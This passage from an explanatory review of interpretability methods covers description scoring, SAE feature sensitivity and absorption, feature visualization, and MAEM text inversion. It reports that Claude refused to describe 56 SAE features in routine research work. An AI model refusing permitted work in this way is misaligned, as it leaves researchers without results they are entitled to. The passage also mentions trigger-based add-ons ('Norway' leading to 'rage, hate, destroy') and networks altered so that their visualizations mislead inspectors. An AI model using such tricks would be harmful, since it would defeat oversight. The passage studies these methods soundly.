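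Bills and colleagues had a causal test of their own, which they call ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulator's guesses and measured how much the model's predictions changed, compared with setting the neuron to its average:

score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

A score of 1 means that the guesses can stand in for the neuron perfectly, and 0 means they are no better than the average. This test is expensive, and they mostly used correlation instead because it seemed a reasonable proxy. A good ablation score also wouldn't guarantee success at patching. The guesses could reproduce a neuron's activations without the neuron having any part in how the model recalls that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. (Other researchers write descriptions from a unit's effects on the output.)

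### Have descriptions improved?

GPT-4 is now an old model, and people mostly describe SAE features instead of neurons, so these results could be out of date. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a newer comparison in *SAEExplainer*. They gave each description to a language model, which wrote ten sentences that ought to activate the feature strongly. A sentence counted as a success if the feature's activation reached at least half its recorded maximum. The table shows the success rate for 300 features per layer. The first column is for Neuronpedia's default descriptions, which GPT-4o mini wrote.

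| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21% | 39% | 40% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 28% | 49% | 49% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 34% | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 28% | 47% | 50% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 38% | 35% | 44% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16% | 19% | 19% | 27% |

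Stronger models clearly write better descriptions. For example, the weaker GPT-4o mini described one feature as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about HTML buttons, written from this description, didn't activate the feature at all. The feature seems to respond to parts of the programming language Dart. But a stronger model can also generalize too far from the examples. GPT-5 described another feature as responding to verbs in the third person singular, when its examples were film titles containing the word "Hates".

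SAEExplainer, the researchers' own system, has an advantage here because they trained it to write descriptions that lead to high activations. This training could favour descriptions that name one strong trigger and omit everything else the feature responds to. The test wouldn't penalise that omission, since it counts misses and not unexplained responses. The threshold is also strict, because a sentence that reaches 40% of the record activation counts as a failure.

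He and colleagues also asked three people to use the descriptions. Each person read a description and two similar texts, and had to say which one activated the feature. Guessing would give 25 right answers out of 50. The three people averaged 31 with the default descriptions, nearly 41 with Claude's, and nearly 44 with SAEExplainer's.

### Measuring sensitivity without a description

When a sentence fits the description but the feature doesn't activate, the description may be wrong, or the feature may respond unreliably to what it seems to represent. The tests so far can't distinguish these explanations. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by measuring sensitivity without using a description.

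For each feature, they searched a sample of 2 million tokens for 15 short passages that activate it. Ten were the strongest examples, and the other five came from the rest of the range, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. They gave the passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the active tokens marked, and asked for new ones that kept whatever the examples had in common and varied in the same ways. They then measured the feature's sensitivity on ten of the new passages. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description of the feature to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

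Their main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of the small model Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that passed two filters. A feature had to activate often enough to provide 15 examples, and it had to respond to at least 90% of those examples after the researchers cut them to about 20 tokens. Without the second filter, a failure might only mean the feature needs a longer context. This filter removed 51% of the features from SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million in their comparison of SAEs of different sizes. The results therefore apply to fairly common features that depend on nearby words.

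Of these features, 1,347 had descriptions that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, and 94% of those responded to more than half of the new passages. The other 82 responded to half or fewer, and 23 of them responded to a fifth or fewer. These cases are worrying because a researcher who saw clear examples and a high-scoring description would have had no reason to doubt the description.

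Bad imitations by GPT-4.1-mini don't seem to explain most of the failures. Annotators compared 102 passages with the examples for a feature, without knowing where each passage came from. The passages included 24 real examples, 62 imitations that had failed to activate the intended feature, and some imitations written for a different feature. The annotators called 79% of the failed imitations "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, and rated only one failed imitation "unrelated". However, the group of real examples was small, and at least one annotator was also an author.

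Features were more likely to be inactive when the important word came near the start of a passage, which may account for three of the eight well-described features that had a sensitivity of zero. Some features may also follow a consistent rule that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the annotators noticed. If a feature is active on "watermelon" only in sentences about prices, and 15 examples don't make that obvious, a sentence about a watermelon-eating contest will seem to match the examples even though the feature is inactive on it. Low sensitivity then means that the examples are misleading, though the feature isn't arbitrary.

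Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so features failed to activate about twice as often. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of SAE, and it persisted when they adjusted for how often features are active. The true decline could be steeper, since the filter removed far more features from the largest SAEs and presumably spared the more reliable ones. Lower sensitivity is a drawback of larger SAEs, which people usually train to get more specific features and a more accurate reconstruction.

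### Why a feature for S might skip "short"

Some misses result from how SAEs learn. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the feature absorption mentioned earlier, where a feature has exceptions because a more specific feature takes over, in *A is for Absorption*. They trace it to hierarchies, where one thing always comes with another, just as the word "short" always comes with a first letter S.

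Let p be the model's direction for "starts with S" and c its direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Ignoring everything else, the model represents "sand" as p and "short" as p + c. An SAE could have one feature for each direction. On "short", both features would have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. Alternatively, the feature for "short" could point along (p + c)/√2 and reconstruct the word by itself, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good, and a penalty on total activation is about 30% lower, as long as the feature for S stays silent on "short". It can do so by computing

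f = ReLU(x · p − x · c)

which is 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short". Training rewards exactly the exception that makes the feature's apparent meaning wrong.

Chanin and colleagues first showed this in an artificial setting, where they knew the right answer. They generated data from four directions and trained an SAE with four features. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Then they changed the data so that one direction, the more specific one, occurred only together with another, more general one. The feature for the general direction stopped activating whenever the specific direction was present, and the specific feature's direction became a mixture of the two. The other two features were unaffected.

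The same thing happens in real models. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seems to respond to tokens that start with S, and there are no exceptions among its top examples. But it's inactive on "short", where feature 1085 is active instead. A reader would describe feature 1085 as responding to the word "short", which is correct but incomplete. Its direction also contains some of the model's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth as much as feature 6510's does. On "short", feature 1085 is about five times as active as feature 6510 usually is, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 usually does.

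To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers prompted it for the first letter of "short" and ablated one feature at a time. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on how strongly the model favoured S over other letters. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction and repeated the test. The model therefore does represent "short" as starting with S, but the SAE's feature 6510 misses it, so anyone who took feature 6510 as a readout of the model's spelling information would get this word wrong.

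Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of published ones. Changing the SAE's size or the number of active features didn't eliminate it. First-letter features tended to have many misses and few false alarms in SAEs that allow few active features, and the reverse in SAEs that allow many. Tian and colleagues likewise found higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features. Absorption could also help explain why sensitivity falls in larger dictionaries, which have room for more specific features, but Tian and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

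First letters are convenient for studying absorption because anyone can check the right answer for every token. It's much harder to count the exceptions to a feature for deception or harmful requests, so we know less about how often absorption affects the features people most want to rely on.

### Sorting the failures

If a description fails, it would be useful to know whether to rewrite it or retrain the SAE. Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help people decide. It's an interactive tool that shows a feature's examples from four levels of activation next to descriptions by three language models. The user puts each feature into one of five categories:

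- *Well-explained*: the descriptions capture what the examples share.
- *Missed syntax*: they leave out a surface pattern, such as a prefix.
- *Missed context*: they leave out a topic, a domain or a tone.
- *Noisy activation*: the examples have no coherent pattern.
- *Incoherent splitting*: two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary.

If a description misses syntax or context, rewriting it could fix the problem. Rewriting can't fix noisy activation or incoherent splitting, because these are faults in the SAE.

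Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours using DECODE on an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each sorted about a hundred features into categories by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest. The table gives the range across the three researchers.

| Category | Labelled by hand | Share of all 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|
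| Well-explained | 40–61 | 45–51% |
| Noisy activation | 16–25 | 43–46% |
| Missed syntax | 3–6 | 0.4–7% |
| Missed context | 2–3 | 1–4% |
| Incoherent splitting | 14–26 | 0.1–0.3% |

Taken at face value, these results suggest that about half the features have good descriptions and that a better writer wouldn't improve most of the others. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE would help more than improving the prompts for the descriptions. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' results, where better writers often made a big difference, but the two studies define success differently.

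The percentages are less reliable than they look. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They scored agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 of the five categories so that rare and common ones count equally. The experts' own labels scored 0.60–0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23–0.29. Each expert's complete set, which combined the two, scored 0.37–0.41, barely above the 0.36 for a simple rule based on automatic scores. Pooling all three experts' labels raised this to 0.62, mainly because human labels replaced the classifier's. The reference features were unusually hard cases, so the classifier may do better on the rest.

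The experts labelled 18–24% of the features they inspected by hand as noisy activation, and the share was about twice that after the classifier had finished. Neither figure is a good estimate, because the inspected features weren't a random sample. DECODE sends features with low automatic scores straight to the failure categories, using a default cut-off that roughly balances adequate and inadequate descriptions. The nearly even split between the two may partly reflect that cut-off. A "noisy" label can also just mean that an expert couldn't find the pattern. One expert marked a feature described as "missing" as a failure because few of its examples seemed to match, then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the label to well-explained.

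Incoherent splitting is the category closest to absorption. One expert found a feature that was active on "station", "static", "Stanford" and seemingly every other word beginning with "sta", except "state". A second feature was active only on "state". Each description was accurate by itself, and the expert noticed the odd boundary only by comparing the two sets of examples.

The tiny share of such cases doesn't show that absorption is rare. By default, DECODE compares two features only if their directions have a similarity of at least 0.40. The direction of the "short" feature had a similarity of 0.12 to the model's direction for "starts with S", so DECODE would probably never compare a pair like that. The experts also judged the descriptions mainly against passages on which the feature was active, so a feature could count as well-explained even if it stayed inactive on many inputs that fit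 its description. One expert wanted to type in new sentences and see whether a feature responded, to settle questions that the fixed examples left open.

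## Inputs generated to excite a unit

Typing in new sentences, as the DECODE user wanted to do, tests one guess at a time. *Activation maximization*, the usual way of making a feature visualization, automates the search for inputs that excite a unit. Because it generates inputs instead of selecting them from a dataset, it could avoid the limits of a web corpus with hardly any Serbian, or of photographs in which nearly all the curves belong to clocks. But researchers have to constrain the search to get inputs that people can interpret, and those constraints affect what people see.

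### From noise to a picture

A network computes an activation from an image's pixels through a chain of simple operations. A program can therefore work out how much a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower the activation. This list of slopes is the *gradient*. Activation maximization starts from random noise and repeats one step:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation and η sets the size of the step.

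As a simple example, a unit might receive only two pixels, p and q, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and have an activation of 3p − 2q. If both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is 0.5. The gradient is 3 for p and −2 for q, so with a step size of η = 0.1, the first step moves p to 0.8 and q to 0.3, which raises the activation to 1.8. After two more steps, p is white, q is black and the activation is at its maximum of 3. A real image contains more than 100,000 pixel values, and the gradient changes as the image changes, so the program recalculates it at every step, often for hundreds of steps.

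Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) make the best-known case for this method in *Feature Visualization*. They argue that it avoids the confounding in natural examples, because the gradient only changes the pixels that affect the activation. If a unit responds only to dogs' eyes, optimisation should not draw a face around them. The method can also target several units at once. When they optimised an image for a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron together, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

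This argument shows that everything the program adds to the image helps to excite the unit, at least before anyone constrains the image. It doesn't show that the unit needs those things, or that they are what excites it in ordinary photographs. One of their own examples illustrates the difference. A neuron's optimised image showed two eyes and downward curves, as if the neuron detected the top of a dog's head. They then generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The neuron seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur, and the dataset examples broadly agreed. (They included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.)

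A single optimised image can therefore show only one of the things a unit responds to, much as the top ten passages for the oven unit showed only recipes. Generating varied images helps, and for another neuron this revealed cats, foxes and cars. But *Feature Visualization* warns that pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

### How the constraints shape the picture

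Without constraints, the program usually produces static. The image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit strongly and never occur in photographs. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the usual remedy as

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural and λ sets how much the penalty matters. If λ is zero, the result is static. If it is very large, the program gives up on exciting the unit and produces the most natural-looking image it can.

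One common penalty discourages differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image at each step has a similar effect. Both remove real edges along with the static, so a unit that responds to fine texture may appear to respond to something smoother. Another approach shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after these changes can build up.

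The strongest constraint is to search only among images that a second neural network, trained to produce realistic images, can generate. The results look like photographs, but *Feature Visualization* and Fel and colleagues both point out that nobody can tell which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. If the generator was trained only on images where eyes appear in faces, it will probably produce a face for a unit that responds to eyes, bringing back the confounding that optimisation was supposed to remove.

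The weaker constraints avoid this problem but often fail on newer networks. Fel and colleagues report that the 2017 method needed at least a dozen kinds of transformations, such as shifts and rotations, for VGG, an older image network, and that no number was enough for modern networks. For a vision transformer, the optimised images contained much more fine detail than photographs.

The MACO method treats an image as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changes only the phases to excite the unit. Experiments on human vision suggest that we recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs no generator and produces legible images for large networks.

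Even so, some of the natural look of these images comes from ImageNet rather than from the unit. If a unit responds most to unusually fine detail, its image still can't contain more of it than the average photograph does. MACO can also fade out the areas that mattered least during the optimisation. Fel and colleagues do this because irrelevant patterns can encourage viewers to see what they expect, but the fading also determines which parts of the picture viewers notice.

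Some choices come down to taste. For one illustration in *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) stopped the optimisation where the image looked best, and they remark that there is no principled way to choose the stopping point. A visualization is therefore legible partly because its makers chose a version they found legible.

### Does the network treat generated images like photographs?

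Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a generated image excites the same units as the photographs it is supposed to explain, which a viewer can't judge by eye. They generated images for units in the last layer of Inception-V1, the network that contains the curve detectors. Each of these units stands for one class of object, so it is clear what each should respond to.

They recorded the activations throughout the network and compared pairs of images, layer by layer, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if two images rank a layer's activations in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They then put the results on a scale with two reference points:

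score = (r_generated − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_generated is the average correlation between the generated images for a class and photographs of that class. The other two averages are the correlations between photographs of the same class and between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer two photographs of cats have a correlation of 0.30, while a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane have a correlation of 0.20. If generated images of cats have a correlation of 0.21 with photographs of cats, the score is 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the generated images correlate with photographs of cats as strongly as those photographs correlate with each other.

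The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, photographs of a class were no more similar to generated images of that class than to photographs of something else, such as a flower or a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Comparing every pair of photographs across all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so the test covered ten randomly chosen classes with ten generated images each.

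Ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain this result. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with reference photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are some 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to none of the network's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than generated images were to ImageNet photographs. However, generated images may be far stranger than anything in either collection.

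The test has weaknesses. The correlation covers every position as well as every channel, so an image with the right parts in unusual places could score badly. This may matter because visualizations often repeat a pattern across the whole image. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much it matters. The scale also doesn't show how far apart its reference points are, and Geirhos and colleagues had to leave out a few layers where photographs of the same class were hardly more alike than photographs of different classes.

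They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad claim to base on the last layer of one network, and they accept that other networks might give different results. But the finding does weaken the common inference that if a picture generated for "cat" shows whiskers and pointed ears, the network recognises real cats by those features. The inference may be wrong if the picture excites the "cat" unit through different intermediate units than real cats do.

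Passing the test wouldn't prove that a visualization is right, either. Suppose all the cows in the training data stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A visualization that showed realistic cows on grass would pass but still mislead people about what the unit responds to. Someone with access to a network can also deliberately alter it so that its visualizations show unrelated pictures while its accuracy barely changes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at dataset examples too.

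### What the extremes can't guarantee

Better optimisation might produce images that the network processes normally. But Geirhos and colleagues also prove that even perfect visualisations would leave a problem. Suppose we know which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. We would like to use this to predict the unit's activation on any other input.

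Their proof relies on pairs of functions like these two, where x measures how sharply a line in a picture bends, on a scale from 0 to 1.

f(x) = 0 up to x = ½, and 2x − 1 after that

g(x) = 2x up to x = ½, and 1 after that

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| g(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualizations could be identical: a straight line for the minimum and a tight bend for the maximum. Yet the two functions differ at every point in between. On a moderate bend, where x is 0.5, the first unit is silent and the second is fully active. (Each function has a flat stretch, so its lowest or highest point isn't unique, but tilting the flat parts very slightly would fix that.)

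Anyone who has only the visualizations must make the same prediction for both units. At x = 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for each unit, and any other prediction is wrong by more for one of them. Someone without the visualizations can also guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by always guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activation, so the visualizations don't reduce the worst-case error.

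The theorem applies to several broad classes of functions, including neural networks, networks trained to minimise their error, piecewise linear functions, and functions that only rise or only fall. For any function in one of these classes, another function in the same class has the same extremes, but the same prediction method gets it badly wrong. Knowing the extremes doesn't even guarantee that we can tell whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed error is smaller, but we still can't reliably tell which extreme the activation is closer to.

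Geirhos and colleagues prove that prediction is guaranteed for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single number, because two points determine a line. The guarantee fails for straight-line functions of two numbers. For example, if both inputs run from 0 to 1, a unit with activation x₁ and a unit with activation 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. A weaker prediction is possible if we know that a function changes slowly enough, because we can then tell whether its value at a new input is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

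### How far the theorem reaches

Visualizations can still be useful even though the theorem rules out a guarantee. It implies that for every unit we read correctly there *could* be another that we would read wrongly, but it doesn't establish how often training produces such units. Perhaps trained networks contain many units like f and few like g, and researchers have learned to expect f. Geirhos and colleagues accept this possibility. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often networks do learn them. People also predict units' responses from generated images better than chance, which is consistent with the theorem.

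If simple functions are easier to read from their extremes, units that behave more like straight lines should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 for which earlier experiments had measured how well visualizations helped people. They started from photographs that strongly activated each unit, optimised them further and measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. The gradient of a straight-line function never changes direction. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the early steps were somewhat easier to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). But the correlation weakened when the researchers included later steps, and a different measure of straightness showed no relationship with interpretability (a correlation of 0.02, p = 0.86). They call the evidence very preliminary.

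The theorem also applies only to someone who has nothing but the extremes, and a researcher can run the network on any input. A single picture of a moderate bend would distinguish f from g. Cammarata and colleagues did something similar with the curve detectors when they varied the radius and orientation of their drawn curves. One extra measurement won't settle the matter for a unit with thousands of inputs, but it can rule out a specific mistake.

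The argument also applies to natural examples. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave differently quite close to them. A list of top-activating photographs would pass their test of how the network processes images, because photographs are natural, but it is no better guarantee of how the unit behaves over the rest of its range.

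### From pictures to text

Text is harder to optimise than an image because it consists of separate tokens, which a program can't adjust by small amounts as it can a pixel's brightness. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to deal with this problem.

One method, GCG, starts from a string of random tokens. It repeatedly uses the gradient to find candidate replacements, tests hundreds of them and keeps the best. The results look as random as the starting point. A related method, EPO, also penalises improbable text, in the same way that λR(x) penalises unnatural images. That helps, but one of the strings it produced still began "ECON ONE The CAT Inherited The QUILT".

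Others have trained language models to do the writing. InversionView, from 2024, learned to reconstruct the text that had produced a given activation. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' own system, MAEM, starts in a similar way but then learns from the effect its text has. It is a modified copy of the model they want to interpret, Qwen3.6-27B. They insert a direction v into the copy's activations, and it writes a short text x. The original model then reads the text, and the copy's reward is

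s(v, x) = max over t of cos( v, h_t(x) )

where h_t(x) is the original model's list of activations at token t in layer 42, and cos measures how closely two directions agree. The reward is high if any token in the text pushes the model's activations in the direction v. Nobody has to label anything, and anyone can check a text by running the original model on it.

In the first test, v came from an activation that the model produced while processing an ordinary web page. The table shows how closely texts from each method reproduced it after the researchers subtracted the model's average activation. They ran GCG and EPO on only 64 of the 486 activations because both are slow.

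| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| GCG | 0.39 |
| EPO | 0.40 |
| Best passage from 10 million tokens of web text | 0.57 |
| MAEM, one text | 0.76 |
| MAEM, best of eight | 0.82 |

GCG and EPO were optimising a slightly different version of the score, so they might do better than these results suggest. But MAEM's lead over the web text is clear, and its writing was fluent: a separate language model assigned it a slightly higher probability than the original passages. Although MAEM was trained only on English web text and directions from an English SAE, it beat a search of the relevant corpus in 12 of 21 other languages and subjects. It did worse than the search in seven, including Hindi, Thai and two languages for formal mathematical proofs.

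Texts with closely matching activations can be about different things. One of the original passages explained that milk from different mothers varied. MAEM's best texts said that different mothers' guts contained different bacteria, and their activations had a similarity of about 0.88 to the original's. The sentences share a structure and the idea of variation between mothers, but a reader who saw only the generated ones would conclude that the activation was related to guts. The study also measures similarity at only one layer, and it doesn't repeat Geirhos and colleagues' test to check whether earlier layers process the generated text normally.

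Generated text worked better than web text for identifying steering vectors, the directions researchers add to a model's activations to steer it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built vectors for 334 known concepts and asked another language model to pick the right concept from ten, using eight texts for each vector. It chose correctly 96% of the time with texts generated by MAEM and 61% with the best passages from the web. Steering vectors can lie outside the range of activations that ordinary passages produce, so a corpus can be a poor place to look for examples.

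Another result is harder to interpret. Small add-ons were trained to make the model produce certain words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". Each add-on changes the model's activations along one direction. When MAEM was given this direction, 85% of its texts contained at least one of the add-on's words, compared with about 2% of the best web passages. But MAEM's texts hardly activated the direction. Their best similarity to it averaged 0.066, about what a search of the web text finds for a random direction and slightly below the web passages' 0.088.

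MAEM had evidently learned to read the direction. Its texts almost never contained the words hidden by a different add-on, so the right words can't be there by luck. But the texts worked more like descriptions of the direction and weren't examples of what excites it. Running the original model on them wouldn't have shown that they were right. As with the image generators, some of the content comes from MAEM itself.

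### Generated texts as material for descriptions

De Schamphelaere and colleagues then tested whether generated texts are better than corpus examples for describing SAE features. They took 512 features from an SAE with about 131,000. For each feature, MAEM generated 64 texts. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote one description from the 16 texts that activated the feature most strongly, and another from the 16 top-activating passages in 10 million tokens of web text. Claude then used each description to judge whether each of 40 new web passages activated the feature, which 20 of them did.

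| Examples behind the description | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages | 71% | 91% | 81% |
| Generated texts | 38% | 99% | 68% |

Guessing would average 50%. The descriptions from generated texts were too narrow. They rarely applied to passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed 62% of the passages that did.

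Weak examples don't seem to be the cause. The best of eight generated texts activated the feature more strongly than any web passage 31% of the time. One feature, for example, responded to reports of scientific findings, with words such as "identified", "revealed" and "discovered". MAEM's strongest text activated it at 17.0, compared with 15.7 for the best web passage. But MAEM's top texts were all variations on a sentence about an analysis that had found many known genes or compounds, and Claude described the feature as responding to that template. This description scored 62%, compared with 88% for the one based on web passages.

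MAEM's texts varied less than the top web passages. On a measure of how many texts out of eight are distinct, MAEM's averaged 2.2 and the web passages 2.9. MAEM's training rewards the single best text and doesn't reward variety. However, giving Claude the 16 most varied of the 64 texts instead of the 16 strongest raised the average score only to 69%. All 64 may show the same aspect of the feature, in which case no selection from them would help. The generated texts also led to worse descriptions at every level of activation, so the problem isn't only that they miss the feature's weak responses.

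The comparison favours the web passages in two ways. The descriptions were tested on other web passages, which gave an advantage to those based on web text, and nobody tested them on generated texts. The web examples were also longer, with about 1,020 tokens per feature compared with 545. These differences might account for some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain why the web-based descriptions accepted nearly twice as many active passages.

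Generated texts sometimes led to better descriptions. For a feature that responds to "perpetuate", the top web passages were about conflict and harmful stereotypes, and the description based on them mentioned negative conditions and inequality. MAEM generated texts about earthquakes and future generations, and the description based on those scored 88%, compared with 72% for the one based on web passages. The corpus had supplied a misleading context, which generated inputs ought to prevent.

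### Refusals and rare features

Claude refused to describe 56 of the 512 features when it received generated texts and six when it received web passages. Of the 56 refusals, 31 were for features in the rarest quarter. The scores above leave out the features Claude refused to describe. If we count each refusal as a guess, the score for generated texts falls to 66% and the score for web passages stays at 81%. Refusals therefore don't explain the overall gap, but they make the comparison for rare features unreliable.

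MAEM worked less well on rare features. For the rarest quarter, the best of eight texts activated the feature 62% of the time, compared with 97–98% for the rest. About 6% of all features stayed inactive on all 64 texts.

The features that MAEM failed to activate were active a median of 2,760 times in a larger sample of about 61 million tokens, so a lack of suitable text doesn't explain the failures. When Claude Opus 5 received 16 web passages for each feature instead of the feature's direction, it wrote new texts that activated 85% of the features in the rarest quarter. The passages contained information that MAEM couldn't get from the direction alone.

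MAEM had the most trouble with features that depend on a token's position in a structure. It failed on 38% of features for templates and 25% of those for lists and tables, but on only 2% of features for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction doesn't fully specify the context these features need, so other systems that work from a direction alone may fail on them too. Extra training on the failures made things worse. In one attempt, MAEM learned to activate 26 more features but lost the ability to activate 304 others.

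When MAEM failed, it generated coherent text about something related to what the feature responds to. Someone reading eight such texts could easily think of a description for the feature. They would have to run the model to find out that the feature was inactive on all eight.

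## Coherent examples where the model has learned nothing

As MAEM's failures show, coherent examples can be misleading. What a coherent set is worth depends on how often such sets appear anyway. A *likelihood ratio* expresses this:

LR = P(coherent examples | the model learned the concept) / P(coherent examples | it did not)

We multiply our earlier odds by this ratio to get the new odds. If we started with even odds that a unit encodes oven temperatures, a ratio of 5 makes them 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, however coherent the list looks.

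### What the BERT figures are worth

In the BERT study, 80% of the 25 neurons and 82% of the 33 random directions had an agreed pattern in their top ten sentences. Suppose we want to know whether neurons are special, in the sense that they have meanings an arbitrary mix of neurons lacks. The random directions then show what to expect if they aren't, and the ratio is

0.80 / 0.82 = 0.98

With so few cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.76 to 1.26. Even a ratio of 1.26 would raise a 50% chance only to 56%. Some of the 25 neurons may encode nothing and so lower the 80% figure, but even if every neuron that encodes a concept produced a coherent list, the ratio would be only 1/0.82, or 1.22.

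The random directions may still have content. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns that annotators agreed on about six times as often in sentences chosen by a random direction as in sentences chosen by chance. The comparison between neurons and random directions is evidence against a privileged role for neurons in that layer, but it doesn't show what lists of sentences look like when a model has learned nothing, because BERT is a trained model.

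The ratio is much higher for a concept that someone names in advance. If 82% of arbitrary directions give a coherent list, but only 1% of those lists are about oven temperatures, such a list would appear by chance about 0.8% of the time, and the ratio could exceed 100. This advantage disappears if the researcher finds the unit by searching 100,000 candidates for a list about oven temperatures, because about 820 of them would have one by chance.

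### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights to see what happens when the model has learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each. An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a model starts from for each token.

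| Version | Weights | Embedding of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Random except embeddings | random | learned |
| Random throughout | random, on the same scale as the trained ones | random but fixed |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | random but fixed |
| Control | learned | new noise every time the token occurs |

All of the SAEs were themselves trained, on 100 million tokens of text. For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features from their examples. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activate the feature. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability of ranking a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, and guessing gives 0.5.

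The random models' scores were much closer to the trained models' scores than to the control's. This held across model sizes and for most layers, and in the largest model the trained version's scores fell in the later layers. The score also depended little on the quality of the SAE. When Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs that reconstructed Pythia-1B's activations poorly, the descriptions scored about as well as before.

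If a high score is about as likely for a random model as for a trained one, it is little evidence that the model *learned* something, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The score can still be evidence that the description fits the feature.

One measure did separate the models. Heap and colleagues took each feature's top examples, worked out the share p of its total activation that fell on each distinct token, and calculated the entropy

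H = −Σ p log₂ p

A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as we would expect if later features depend less on particular words, but stayed low in the random models. The control's entropy was high throughout, but its descriptions were poor. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

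Heap and colleagues call this measure preliminary, and entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction. A feature for a word and its plural would have a higher entropy than one for the singular alone, without being much more abstract. In an early version of their paper, they suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the later version, they are more cautious and attribute the problem to the average scores, which don't show whether a feature is interesting.

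### How words survive a random network

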